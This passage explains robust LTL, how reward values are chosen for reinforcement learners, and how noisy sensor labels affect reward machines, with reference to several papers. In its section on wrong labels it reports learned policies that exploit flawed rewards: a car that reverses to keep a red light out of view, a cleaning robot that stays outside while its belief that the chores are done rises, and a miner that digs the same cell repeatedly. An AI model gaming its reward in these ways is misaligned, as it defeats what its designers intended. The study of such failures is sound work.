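The five values are most useful for formulas that contain an assumption, such as "if the floor is always dry, the robot always stays upright". In LTL, a single wet step makes the assumption false, and the robot may then fall over at every step without violating the formula. In robust LTL, the implication is fully true only if the guarantee has at least as high a value as the assumption. So if the floor is wet only finitely often, the robot may fall only finitely often. Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann, in *Robustness-by-Construction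 Synthesis*, describe this as limiting the system's violations in proportion to its environment's. This sense of "robust" differs from the three described earlier.

Robust LTL does not preserve every LTL equivalence. If a robot touches the hazard exactly once, G ¬hazard has the value 0111. But F hazard is fully true after one contact, and negation turns a fully true formula into a fully false one, so ¬F hazard has the value 0000. Replacing G ¬hazard with ¬F hazard, which changes nothing in LTL, therefore removes the distinction between touching the hazard once and touching it constantly.

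The values also lose much of their meaning on finite runs, where GF p and FG p are both true exactly when p holds at the last step. If a designer checked Tabuada's four formulas at the end of a finite episode, a run where p held only at the last step would get 0111, while a run where p failed only at the last step would get 0001. After a single mistake, a learner rewarded this way would have little reason to satisfy p again before the last step.

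No published work appears to have trained a reinforcement learner on robust LTL. Researchers have used this logic for model checking, for monitoring running systems, and for synthesis, in which software computes a controller from a known model of the environment. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) extends the idea to probabilistic logics, again for model checking. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) use a different graded logic, a quantitative version of LTLf, to give a reinforcement learner frequent rewards during a run.

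Synthesis usually treats the environment as an opponent. In one example from Nayak and colleagues, the controller can guarantee only that p holds infinitely often (0011). If the opponent makes a bad move, the controller can make p hold forever from then on (0111). The paper's adaptive strategies do this, but an ordinary worst-case strategy may not. A reinforcement learner would also have an incentive to do it if its reward for 0111 were higher than for 0011.

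Someone would have to choose those rewards, because the five values are only ranked, and the choice can change which policy the learner should prefer. Suppose one policy achieves 1111 in 90% of runs and 0000 in the rest, while another always achieves 0111. With rewards of 1 for 1111 and 0 for 0000, the first policy averages 0.9, so it is better than the second if the reward for 0111 is 0.75 but worse if that reward is 0.95.

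The extra computation for robust LTL is sometimes modest. Tabuada reports that checking each of eight formulas on a model of a telephone system took between 1.03 and 3.5 times as long with robust LTL as with ordinary LTL. Seven of the formulas were false under LTL, and robust LTL distinguished among them, giving four the value 0001 and three the value 0011. The difference can be larger for synthesis, where the worst-case time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula for both logics but has a larger base for robust LTL.

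### When the labels are wrong

Even a correct formula can lead to the wrong behaviour if a sensor misreports the facts the formula refers to. Under "eventually goal", a single false detection permanently moves the automaton to its success state. If a detector wrongly reports the goal on 1% of steps, independently each time, the chance of at least one false report in 100 steps is 63%. Requiring two detections in a row reduces that chance to about 1%, but it also changes the task, because a robot that passes through the goal for only one step no longer succeeds.

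Repeated checks help much less when the same error recurs. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) illustrates this with a mining robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, so it can only estimate the chance that each cell contains gold. The paper compares three ways of tracking progress on the task.

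The Naive method treats any chance of at least 50% as certain. One cell has an estimated 60% chance of containing gold but contains pyrite. After digging there, the robot assumes it has gold and heads for the depot.

Independent belief updating keeps a probability instead, but treats every dig as new evidence. At a cell with a 30% chance of gold, the robot's belief that it has gold is 0.3 after one dig and 0.51 after two. After k digs, it is

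$$1 - 0.7^k,$$

which is 0.97 for ten digs. The true chance is still 0.3, because the cell either contains gold or it doesn't. In training, the robot learned to dig at the same cell again and again.

Temporal dependency modelling estimates progress from the whole history, so it can account for two observations sharing the same error. In the mining task, it updates the belief only on the first dig at each cell. The robot then learned to dig at several different cells, which raises its chance of having gold.

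The same errors appeared in tasks with camera images. In one, a car with a forward-facing camera lost reward for running a red light. With the Naive method, it often reversed through the junction, which kept the light out of view. In another task, a cleaning robot had to make sure a kitchen was clean. With independent updating, it often stayed outside while its belief that the chores were done kept rising. Temporal dependency modelling performed well on all the tasks and came close to a learner with perfect labels.

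This method needs more information than the others. For the image and robotics tasks, Li and colleagues trained its predictor on 2,000 episodes labelled with the reward machine's true state at each step, and the policies also needed correct rewards during training. The predictor estimates progress through one machine, so a designer who edits the formula may have to collect new labels and retrain the predictor. A detector of basic facts, such as whether the light is red, can be used with many formulas.

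If the designer doesn't know the reward machine, the learner can infer one from the noisy labels. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called Prob-IRM. It searches for a new machine whenever the current one probably fails to explain a run. The search minimises the length of the machine's description plus a penalty for each run the machine does not explain. The penalty is larger for runs whose labels are more certain. Prob-IRM performed about as well as methods with handwritten machines, and better than a neural network that learned from the history alone.

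Because of this trade-off, the search can leave out a rule that rarely matters. Suppose an office robot must never touch a decoration, and that adding this rule lengthens the machine's description by 5. If only a few uncertain runs show what happens when the robot touches one, and their penalties add up to 4, the search selects the machine without the rule. More runs in which the robot touches a decoration would raise the total penalty and could make the search include the rule, but the robot would have to break the rule to produce them.
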